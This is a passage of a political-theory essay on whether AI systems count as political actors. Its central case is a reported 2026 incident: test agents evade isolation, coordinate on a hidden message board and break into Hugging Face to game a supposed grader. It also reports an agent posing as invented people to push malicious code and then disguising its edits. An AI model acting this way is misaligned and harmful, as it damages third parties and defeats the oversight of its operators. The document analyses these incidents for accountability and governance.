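This gives a reason to speak of a system's goals whenever we could predict less without them. To call the system an actor in politics or the economy, one also has to show that its choices affected an outcome people care about. A chess program has a goal but isn't such an actor, because it can pursue that goal only by playing chess, and people use it for practice or amusement.

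### Five tests

Conduct is more informative than a chatbot's conversation, which won't settle the dispute because each side can interpret it in its own way. Five questions about conduct seem useful.

1. Does the system pursue goals that nobody requested? A new ultimate aim would be stronger evidence than a new step toward the assigned one.
2. Does it adjust to obstacles by finding other routes, including ones its designers didn't foresee?
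3. Do several systems coordinate, for example by dividing up work, without a person arranging it?
4. Does it persist when nobody is telling it to continue?
5. Would the outcome have been the same if a different operator had given the same instructions, and different if the operator had used another system?

The ring road passes the last test, swapping operators and systems, because it leads to the same place whoever drives on it, and a different road would lead somewhere else. This test can show that an outcome comes from the system, but the other tests are needed to show that it comes from a choice.

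### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a research model the company didn't intend to release. OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a collection of test problems called ExploitGym, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four private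 code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of Hugging Face's servers.

They did this for a rather odd reason. Each agent had to bring back a piece of data as proof that it had broken into its target. The developers of ExploitGym estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to break into through the flaw that the task specifies. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to check how they had obtained the proof. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could simply have handed in the proof. (As with states and companies, words like "expected" and "hope" leave open whether there is a mind behind them.)

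Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, put seven models through a simulated break-in in 122 runs. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent based on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

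### Assigned ends and chosen means

Nobody asked the agents to pursue these goals. OpenAI told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that anything else would count as failure. AISI never told an agent to deceive anyone, although it didn't forbid deception. In both cases, though, the goals were steps toward the ultimate aim people had assigned, which was to pass the test. Similarly, an office clerk who forges a signature to meet a quota chooses the forgery, even though someone else set the quota.

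The agents' willingness to help one another came closest to being a new ultimate aim. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might give the others useful information. One that had most of its time left hesitated, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." These sacrifices were less noble than they sound, because many of the agents thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer illegitimately, so they had little to lose, and others had put pressure on them. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the models' training had included cooperation with other agents in certain cases.

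The agents' goals explain the attack on Hugging Face better than anything else so far. The attack makes sense if the agents wanted to get past a grader that they wrongly thought existed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which appeared before the METR report, states that they broke in to steal solutions. But they could already produce the required proof about two days before the attack began, so it would have had little point if they wanted only the answers. Nobody at OpenAI believed the grader existed, so the explanation has to include what the agents believed. A false belief can also cause a stock market crash, but in that case traders hold the belief.

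The evidence about the agents' motives is unclear. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems sort the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time most of them joined the attack. Each agent could have several reasons: 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 44 were partly just exploring. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, much as people sometimes join a project because everyone else has.

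Farrell and his colleagues could answer that the agents were imitating human stories about hackers, which their training text surely contained. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which does sound like a line from a film. Imitation may well explain the tone, but it explains less well why hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that came from a technical detail in a recent paper.

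### Obstacles, persistence and division of labour

The agents met many obstacles, some of them created by OpenAI. OpenAI reports that earlier groups of agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and that their traffic took down an internal service in early July. The company switched to a fresh copy of the service, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next evening, new agents had built another message board by a different method. They may have had an advantage, because part of the research model's training took place while an earlier board was available.

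Many of the agents ran for days without a person telling them what to do next. They also arranged for the work to continue after they stopped. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time, and the newcomer took over the research. But none of them controlled how long it would run. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but don't know which one. The attack faded, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

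The agents divided the work among themselves. The newcomer that took over the research sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed rules for shared property, under which one agent owned a file and others could ask for a pause or veto a change. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. One agent with access to somebody's email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

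The board was more like an office than a market, because prices coordinate people without anybody assigning work. It was often badly run. One agent, for example, announced a risky step, allowed about forty seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Wijk and colleagues can't say how much the coordination helped and how much it was a distraction. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way past the grader they imagined.

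### The operators' share

People made all of this possible. OpenAI had removed the safeguards it puts on public models and had unintentionally set tasks that no agent could complete. On 27 June, well before the July attack, a monitoring tool alerted its staff to suspicious activity. OpenAI says the staff traced it to test agents with an improvised message board and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company noticed signs of the attack only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats OpenAI's ignorance of what its agents were doing as a main finding. AISI also made mistakes. Faulty prompts in some runs led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

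Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that these are failures of ordinary control that more careful operators would have prevented. The software maintainer who refused the malicious code, for example, was exercising ordinary control. AISI agrees that standard good practice stopped the worst outcomes, but adds that in several cases it did so narrowly and depended on someone being alert.

Still, carelessness gave the agents an opportunity but doesn't explain what they did with it. The attack would probably have happened even if other, equally careless engineers had given the same instructions, because none of OpenAI's engineers had wanted it or known about it. AISI's runs come closer to an experiment, since the same institute ran all seven models. Its figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of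 the 44 with the other five models. So the conduct varied by model even though the operator was the same. The comparison is rough, because AISI used two versions of the exercise, some prompts were faulty, and most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort. But faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

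Replacing a single agent in the Hugging Face attack would have changed very little. Of 533 agents that were already active on the board, over 90 percent joined the attack, often after noting that it was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it". At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, but its refusal made no visible difference. None of the agents alerted a human. About 95 percent were copies of the same research model, as if hundreds of officials in a ministry shared one character and upbringing. That model's tendencies and the group's collective behavior explain the attack more than any one agent's decision does.

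The attack also shows a limit to the argument from slow diffusion. The research model had not diffused at all, and Hugging Face hadn't adopted OpenAI's agents, so caution about new products could not have protected the company.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is better supported for long tasks in which the result has to be right. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The agents missed a large amount of data for one chart and made up differences between two datasets. The researchers believe that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although no team of people could have read everything in six days.

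So the same model could contribute to a break-in that lasted for days and still need people to check its analysis of the record. This is probably because each attempt at a break-in quickly succeeds or fails, and a large group can keep trying after thousands of failures, whereas an analysis can be wrong for weeks before anybody notices. Much of a government's work is closer to analysis than to a break-in, which is some reassurance that AI agents won't soon be able to govern without supervision.

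Relying on GPT-5.6 Sol also weakens the evidence, because the model had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the list of questions, could remove non-public information from the report, and gave the researchers no access to the main model. LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to calling such a review independent. The break-in itself isn't in doubt, since Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI did, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

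### Which kind of actor

An AI system can be used and still act, just as an employee does when an employer uses them. OpenAI was using its agents to measure what they could do when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company with no connection to the test. A full explanation of why Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers has to include the message board, the false belief about the grader and the decision to look for clues elsewhere, none of which came from a person. In this event, the agents therefore met the definition of a political actor, which covers economic outcomes as well as political ones. Meeting that definition doesn't settle whether anyone can hold them responsible.

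The evidence doesn't support a stronger sense of the word, in which AI systems are a party in society with lasting aims of their own. The ultimate aim was OpenAI's, and most of the agents stopped only when something outside them ended their runs. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call AI a fourth societal actor, but they describe this as a "functional, not ontological" claim, which is compatible with the July incidents. Harari's description of a new kind of decision-maker fits how the agents used their discretion, but doesn't sufficiently account for how much of that discretion depended on people who had set an impossible task and weren't watching.

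Both incidents happened in tests with the usual safeguards off, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar conduct in ordinary use. Neither incident was political, but the conditions behind them could occur in any office that gives an AI agent a target it can't reach by permitted means, some freedom in how to reach it, and a supervisor who reads only the results. The city that told its permit agent to clear the backlog and avoid appeals came close to creating these conditions.

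## Corporations and states as earlier non-human actors

A defender of liberal theory could accept that AI systems sometimes act but deny that this is anything new. The French state, BP and the Catholic Church also make decisions without being human, and liberal democracies have centuries of practice in taxing, suing and restricting such bodies. On this view, a theory that can account for BP should also be able to account for the permit agent.

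The reply depends on a comparison, though, and the comparison has to hold for whatever made companies and states governable in the first place.

### Hobbes's artificial person

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes the state as an artificial man, larger and stronger than the people who build it for their protection. In the introduction, he compares it to an automaton, a machine such as a watch that moves by springs and wheels.

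To explain how such a thing can act, Hobbes starts from the stage and the law court. He defines a person as anyone whose words and actions count either as his own or as someone else's. An attorney who signs a contract for a client is an artificial person, because the contract she signs is the client's. Hobbes calls the attorney the "actor" and the client, who owns the action, the "author". Whatever the attorney agrees to within her commission binds the client.

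In Hobbes's account, a crowd can't simply hire an attorney, because it has no single will. Instead, each member agrees with every other member to authorise the same man or assembly, the sovereign, to act for them all. Having one representative makes them one person, and each of them is an author of everything the sovereign does. Hobbes concluded that subjects may not depose their sovereign. Liberals rejected that conclusion but kept the idea that a government acts for people who authorised it.

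Hobbes also considered objects such as bridges and hospitals. An overseer can act in a bridge's name, but the bridge can't authorise him, so his authority has to come from whoever owns or governs it. The permit agent reverses these roles, because the machine acts and the city is the author. Hobbes's rules work well enough while the agent stays within its commission. If it offers a developer something beyond that commission, the offer doesn't bind the city. An attorney who only pretended to have authority would then be bound herself, but software has no means to keep a promise or compensate anyone for breaking it. The developer would have no one to hold to the deal, and Hobbes would say that anyone who doesn't check the commission first takes that risk.

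### How a group can disagree with its members

The political theorist David Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023), stresses that Hobbes's machine, the state, moves but doesn't think. It was meant to work even with a fool in charge, and Hobbes believed that groups tend to be stupider than the people in them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued more boldly in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent with judgements and goals of its own.

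"The company believes" can't always be shorthand for what most of its directors believe, because of a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose a housing board with three members has to fine a landlord if the flat was unfit to live in (p) and the landlord knew it (q).

| | p: the flat was unfit | q: the landlord knew | p and q: fine the landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
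| Bilal | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. But if the board adopts the majority's view on every question, it holds that the flat was unfit and that the landlord knew, yet denies that both are true.

The board could vote on p and q separately and let the results decide whether the landlord is fined. He then pays, although two of the three members think he shouldn't. Or it could vote only on the fine, in which case he doesn't pay, but to explain that decision consistently the board has to reject p or q, each of which a majority accepts. Either way, the board ends up with at least one view that most of its members reject. If the rules add a third condition and each member doubts a different one, all three conditions pass by two votes to one, and voting condition by condition produces a fine that no member supports.

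No voting rule that takes connected questions one at a time, treats them all alike and gives members equal weight can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the members' views across all the questions may still determine the group's view, but not question by question. Hobbes thought that in an assembly, the votes on the smaller side cancel an equal number on the larger, and what remains is the voice of the whole. That works for one question, but it can make the assembly contradict itself when several questions are connected.

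Three people and a sheet of paper can carry out either procedure, so none of this shows that the board has a mind, and whoever chooses the procedure decides whether the landlord pays. List also limits the claim to groups whose behaviour we can't explain without treating them as agents. This excludes pedestrians on a street, and also workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. Some philosophers prefer to start from individuals throughout. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts group agency with Michael Tomasello's research on human morality, and its subtitle asks whether groups really exist. Even if they don't, somebody still has to write the letter to the landlord, so the housing board's problem remains.

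### From social hardware to electronic hardware

List extends the account to AI. His definition of an agent doesn't mention what the agent is made of, so an agent could be made of neurons, circuits or committees. He suggests that group agents are a special case of AI with social hardware. The idea has spread among philosophers who work on groups. At the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, Kendy Hess gave a keynote whose title described organisational structure as "AI technology".

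List argues that an agent needs more than goals to be responsible. It must control its choices and have the information to assess them. It must also be able to judge them right or wrong and respond to that judgement. He thinks well-organised companies can do this through procedures such as compliance departments and ethics committees. People can argue with such a company and sometimes persuade it to change a decision. In 2021 he saw no AI system that met this standard, but no reason in principle why one couldn't.

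Language models have since become fluent in moral argument, which makes the last part of the requirement the important one. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could judge that the attack was outside their task, but the judgement didn't govern what they did. (Companies have been known to do this too.)

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group, such as a company, plausibly fills the responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible. That seems right,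 and it means we need a theory of corporate responsibility before we can develop one for machines.

### The first machines

Runciman applies List's comparison to history, arguing that modern states and companies were the first artificial agents to remake the world, starting in the seventeenth century. They were built to do what individuals can't, and people came to depend on them without fully understanding or controlling them. He calls the result the "First Singularity", borrowing futurists' term for a moment when machines transform human life. Economic growth took off after millennia of near-stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled, but states and companies also produced world wars and colonial exploitation.

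Runciman counts modern states and companies as robots, but not Rome, though it was powerful too. For him, the difference is that the modern versions can be copied. Much the same blueprint works in Denmark and South Korea, which have little else in common. A modern state or company resembles a machine in that it can function with whatever people it happens to have.

If he is right, history supports the liberal reply, since liberal democracies did learn to live with companies, but this took generations and came after a good deal of damage. The reply also leaves out Runciman's point that states and companies built AI and are now competing to control it, so AI systems will work inside these older machines rather than beside them. Until now, he writes, states and companies have never quite escaped their human make-up, and thinking machines may change that.

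### What happens without the people

Corporations and states have been governable largely because they are made up of people. Runciman describes Hobbes's state as a robot made from living human parts that "join in willingly", and these people can also stop cooperating. A company can't dump waste in a river, for example, unless someone opens the valve. That person can refuse or ring a newspaper, and her colleagues can go on strike. If she opens it, a court can send her to prison, along with the manager who told her to.

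The people whom states and corporations rely on don't always have a say in what they do. Runciman mentions the slaves who built the pyramids and the migrant labourers who built stadiums in Qatar, who were used only for their strength. Nor does the presence of people guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for a disaster. List retells Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Because of cases like this, List argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that companies themselves should bear civil and even criminal liability, in addition to their members' liability.

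Unlike a company, an AI agent has no members. List accepts that this is a real difference, since people make up a group but only cause an AI system to exist, much as parents cause an adult child to exist without being part of it. He concludes that AI systems could become more independent of human beings than any company is. This is a problem for anyone who wants to govern them as companies are governed, because a company can't act without people, while the permit agent could keep issuing permits all weekend in an empty office.

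AI agents can refuse, as at least one did in July, but their developer shapes their disposition to refuse and can train it away. No employer can do this so directly to its staff. A large group of agents is also less likely to include one that objects. If seven hundred employees were asked to join a break-in, at least one would probably object, out of conscience or resentment. Copies of one model, as most of the agents in July were, are likely to share whatever scruples they have. Prison is also no use against AI agents, and their owner would bear any fine.

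The technicians who run the data centre and the official who can cancel the contract still matter. But the technicians don't know which permits the agent is refusing, and the official may see only a monthly total, whereas the clerk used to see each file.

AI agents may be easier to govern than officials in that their decisions are easier to examine. List recommends Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's "ethical black box", which, like a flight recorder, records a system's inputs and internal states so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. An auditor could also give a copy of the permit agent the same application many times, changing only the surname, and compare the results, which nobody can do with a clerk. But the auditor needs access to the system, and a clerk can raise the alarm even if nobody has thought to audit her.

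Liberal theory already accommodates non-human actors such as corporations and states, but these are made up of human beings. This becomes less true as AI agents take over the work inside companies and ministries.

### Four actors and five kinds of power

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues start from the same precedent but draw a more hopeful lesson. They argue that institutions came to treat companies and states as actors because it was practical, not because anyone had found that they had an inner life. In their view, the same could happen with AI, and constitutional lawyers already know how to balance powerful actors against one another.

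Their quarrel with the usual analogies is about what each leads regulators to miss:

- **Products.** Product-safety rules, which the EU's AI Act borrows from heavily, concentrate on particular uses and on the moment a system reaches the market. By then its developer has already settled the design.
- **Platforms.** Rules written for social media give individuals rights to an explanation or a remedy. They have little to offer when a system changes what a whole public believes without wronging any one person in particular.
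- **Infrastructure.** Testing a system in advance, as engineers test aircraft or reactors, assumes that somebody can specify the risks beforehand. That is difficult with software that adapts.

These complaints are fair, but a legislature could fix each set of rules without calling AI an actor. The framework must therefore be justified by what it adds, which is an account of who holds which kinds of power. Its actors are People, the State, Enterprises and a subset of AI systems. Each can hold five kinds of power: economic power over resources, epistemic power over what counts as fact, narrative power over how people interpret the facts, authority that people accept as legitimate, and physical force.

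Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think epistemic power feeds the other kinds of power. They cite a fraud-detection system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. The system's power began with classifying a claim as suspicious. That classification acquired the department's authority because frontline staff relied on it, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest it. Since the department decides who receives benefits, a mistaken classification could quickly cause a family economic problems. The same framework describes systems that rank news, which operate on a larger scale. They can determine what citizens see before any public body has noticed the story, so the state ends up reacting to an agenda it didn't set.

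Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want two layers of checks on AI, modelled on James Madison's design for the American constitution. Under the local or dispersed checks, communities could veto an AI deployment, people could override an AI's decisions where the stakes are high, and its authority would lapse unless renewed. The central checks would include oversight bodies that can demand documents, a duty on those who deploy AI to act in the interests of the people affected, and a ban on AI in decisions like criminal sentencing and asylum. Governments would also build their own AI systems to avoid depending on companies. To keep anyone from monopolising knowledge, many independent groups would have access to common research and data, which they could analyse in their own ways.

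Several of these measures would have helped the claimants. An oversight body could have demanded the error rate, and an expiry date would have forced the department to defend the system before using it for another year. But all the measures bind the department or its suppliers, so none requires the fraud detector to be an actor. By the definition used here, it probably wasn't one.

The comparison with Madison is also weaker than it looks because he expected officials to defend the powers of their own offices, so that an ambitious president would meet an equally ambitious Congress. An AI system has no office to defend unless someone gives it that goal. In Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' list of how each actor checks the others, people check the state by voting and protesting, but AI "checks" people by manipulating their choices and companies by means such as manipulating prices. These actions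 harm people and companies, and it would be strange for a constitution to rely on them as restraints.

### Who owns the actor

Many critics probably have a simpler worry, which is that if AI counts as an actor, the company that built it and profits from it can shift the blame onto the AI. The roboticist Noel Sharkey made a similar objection when the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". He said that manufacturers who wanted legal personhood for robots were trying to escape responsibility for their machines.

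List agrees that nobody should get away with harm by saying "the algorithm did it". But he denies that recognising a new agent relieves the existing ones of responsibility. A company's liability doesn't excuse a director who took part in the wrong, and an AI system's liability wouldn't excuse the people who operated it, authorised its use or designed it. This is logically correct but less convincing as a prediction, because companies are also the best-known device for limiting what owners have to pay. Shareholders in a bankrupt company normally lose only what they invested, however much harm the company did.

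Describing states and corporations as actors can mislead even careful writers. Runciman warns that we risk letting states and companies "off the hook" if we forget how they differ from us. A few pages earlier, he writes that if the world ends through war or the exhaustion of natural resources, states and corporations will really have done it, not us. Even in that case, people will have signed the orders.

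Recognizing only human beings as actors can also make explanations less useful. An account of the July attack that mentioned only OpenAI's staff would be a poor guide to preventing the next one. The explanation should include both the agents' actions and the company's mistakes. Naming the agents is evasive only when it means that fewer people have to answer questions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their framework doesn't settle who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. Until someone settles that, companies have an interest in descriptions that leave responsibility vague.

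The four-actor map also has a flaw that good intentions won't fix. It separates AI from Enterprises and counts a company's ownership of a system, and its control over the training data, as checks on AI. Ownership restrains a system only when the owner wants it to do less. If a ranking system makes money by holding people's attention, it serves the company's interest, and the map counts one power as two. The permit agent's supplier might serve two hundred cities. Each would have its own agent, councillors and zoning code, but a single update from the supplier could change how all two hundred agents bargain.

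## Why governments have needed their people

Clerks who issue a city's permits can refuse an order. If the city has an AI agent issue the permits instead, it no longer has to worry about that. Citizens have a similar power over a country's rulers, called citizen leverage. Because rulers need people's work, taxes, military service or compliance, people can demand something in return. Many social scientists think this helps explain why ordinary people have the vote. If they are right, a government that could run on AI agents would have less reason to let people keep the vote, even if no AI system sought power for itself.

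### Work, taxes and soldiers

Peasants fed the kingdoms of Europe for centuries without getting a vote. Being needed gives people political power only if they can withhold what rulers need, and do it together. Industry made this easier. According to the online essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, factories brought large numbers of workers together in cities, where they could form unions, march and strike. Governments meanwhile came to rely on taxes from millions of people and on their willingness to fight, which gave citizens historically unusual leverage.

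*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to give soldiers political rights.

In the best-known version of the theory, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that fear of revolution led rich elites to give the vote to people who were likely to tax them (*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, 2000). In Britain, riots broke out repeatedly in the two decades before the Reform Act of 1832. The prime minister, Earl Grey, opposed universal suffrage but told Parliament that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The act raised the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without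 a vote.

In the 1850s most of the House of Commons saw no need to extend the vote further. A sharp recession followed, and in 1866 riots broke out in London's Hyde Park. The act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and made workers the majority in every urban constituency. By 1927 taxes had grown from about 8 percent of national product to about 19 percent, and the rich paid much higher rates than the poor.

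Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations for why elites extended the vote. The elite's values may have changed, its factions may have competed for new voters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform to gain power. They accept that all of these probably played a part, especially in winning the vote for women, but they think the threat of revolution mattered most in winning it for the poor. This disagreement among historians matters for AI because, if changed values were the main cause, people who lost their leverage might still keep their votes.

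### When revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson turn the history into a simple model. A rich elite governs, and a poor majority can't vote. Everyone owns some capital, which here means land, machines and skills taken together. If the poor revolt, they always win and divide all the capital among themselves, but the fighting destroys part of it. Revolt pays if

μH/λ > h

- h is the capital that each poor person owns now.
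- H is the country's capital per head, counting rich and poor.
- λ is the share of the population that is poor, which is more than half.
- μ is the fraction of the capital that would survive a revolution.

The left side is what each poor person would own after a revolution. Suppose a country has 80 poor people with 1 unit of capital each and 20 rich people with 16 units each. That makes 400 units, or 4 per head, so a revolution would leave each poor person with μ × 4/0.8, or 5μ units. This is more than 1 unit if more than a fifth of the capital survives.

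The elite can try to prevent a revolution by sharing some of its income. But μ may be high just after a lost war and almost zero a few years later, and the poor know that the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed, so a promise to keep paying isn't credible. The elite can make a credible commitment by giving the poor the vote, which lets them set taxes themselves and is hard to take back.

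In this model, the elite extends the vote when the threat of revolution is serious but rare. If the threat returns often, the poor can count on it to keep the payments coming, so the elite can keep political power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, set up a welfare state in the 1880s while landlords still controlled how the countryside voted.

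The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded that year's economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, presents a one-round version of the model. In this version, an elite that could bind itself to a deal would never extend the vote, because it could always offer the poor more than they would get from a revolution. This implies that people got the vote partly because they could not trust their rulers to keep such a deal.

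AI could affect the condition for revolt in two opposite ways. If it made most people's skills worthless, h would fall, and they would have less to lose. In the example, if each poor person owned only a quarter of a unit and the rich owned the rest of the 400 units, the poor would gain from revolt if more than 5 percent of the capital survived. But AI could also make revolt much more costly, or make it fail. In a later book, Acemoglu and Robinson let the elite choose repression when that costs less than giving in. The armed drones that Amodei worries about would make repression cheaper, because it would depend less on soldiers, who can refuse to take part. People might then have a stronger reason to revolt but almost no chance of succeeding.

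### A strike in numbers

People can overthrow a government whether or not anyone needs their work, but a strike only hurts if somebody needs the strikers. An invented example shows how AI could weaken the threat of a strike. Suppose human labour produces 60 of a country's total output of 100. The government expects that if it refuses a certain demand, there is a 0.5 probability that half of this labour will stop, so its expected loss is 15. A concession that would prevent the strike costs 10, so the government does better to concede. Now suppose that AI takes over four-fifths of the human work, while total output and the other figures stay the same. Human labour then produces only 12, the expected loss from a strike falls to 3, and the government does better to refuse.

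| | People do the work | AI does four-fifths of it |
|---|---|---|
| Output from human labour | 60 | 12 |
| Loss if half of this labour stops | 30 | 6 |
| Probability of a strike | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss | 15 | 3 |
| Cost of the concession | 10 | 10 |

The concession is worth making in the first case but not in the second. The government would have stopped conceding much earlier, because the expected loss falls to 10 once AI has taken over a third of the work.

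The example treats all workers as equally hard to replace. In practice a few hundred power-station engineers can do more damage than a much larger number of shop assistants, and AI could increase the leverage of the people who keep data centres running. But a government can buy off a few hundred people without conceding anything to the rest.

The example also ignores growth. If AI raised output to 300, a government could easily afford a concession of 10. A kind government might well make it, but people would then be relying on its kindness.

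### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to take it. In their view, economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to function. Voters and consumers also steer these systems deliberately, but this may matter less than it seems to, since nobody has seen how well such steering works in a society that doesn't need people.

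In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies produce what people want because people spend what they earn. If companies replaced workers with AI systems, much of this money would stop reaching households. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, and students would stop learning skills they expected AI to make worthless.

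In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on dividends or benefits while the economy mostly serves other purposes, such as building more computers. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is growing.

These AI systems would presumably have human owners, though, with wants of their own. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners may be unable to supervise work on such a scale, so power could pass from them to the systems. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from automation alone, which could deprive most people of economic influence while a small number of owners kept theirs.

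Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. An idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas, so a harmful one might survive without people. The paper gives a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile character called Sydney. News stories and social media posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight and people did most of the spreading, so the example is weak evidence that culture no longer needs people.

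The argument about the state is that AI could reduce citizens' leverage over it, even while elections continue. A government that taxes AI profits has less need for productive citizens. One with automated police may be able to stop protests before they start. If AI systems also draft and interpret the laws, people may no longer understand the rules well enough to use them against the state.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these systems to correct another could backfire. If the government supports people who no longer earn wages, for example, they depend on it for their income even though it no longer depends on them.

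In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument with more emphasis on the motives of powerful people. They borrow the idea of a "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil neglect their citizens because they don't need them. They argue that if AI could do nearly all work, companies and governments would lose their reason to invest in people. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, starting by hiring fewer juniors. They want developers to build AI that makes individual workers more useful, and to spread it widely, so that people are still worth investing in.

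In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho deliberately explores a worst case in which AI matches people at nearly all mental work and a few companies control it. Governments would be desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind China, so they would exempt these companies from ordinary rules, help to finance them and protect them from competition. The companies could then buy up energy suppliers and chip makers. They could also wait to raise prices until their customers had dismissed their staff and could not easily go back to relying on people.

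Carvalho's scenario shows that a government that no longer needed workers would depend on its AI suppliers instead. In the strike example, AI ends up producing 48 of the 100 units. If a single company could withdraw all 48, and the government put the probability of that at 0.5, the expected loss would be 24 units, more than workers could ever threaten. That would give the government a good reason to make concessions to the company. Carvalho expects the AI industry to gain a say over public spending in much this way, because governments that can't tax wages will have to make a deal with it.

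He acknowledges much of this depends on AI being expensive to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, just before he finished the essay, and he thought it made extreme concentration less likely. But cheap AI would not give workers back their leverage. A government that could run AI on its own computers would need neither the workers nor the supplier, which might be worse for its citizens.

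Carvalho even suggests that elites might see no reason for the masses to exist. This doesn't follow from the masses' loss of leverage. Governments support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, although pensioners do have votes and working relatives.

### What oil states show

Governments funded by oil are the closest thing to a test of these arguments. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He suggested that governments with oil money face fewer demands because they can tax people lightly and hand out favours, and that they can also afford larger security forces. He also suggested that growth from oil doesn't move people into the kinds of jobs and schools where they learn to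 organise.

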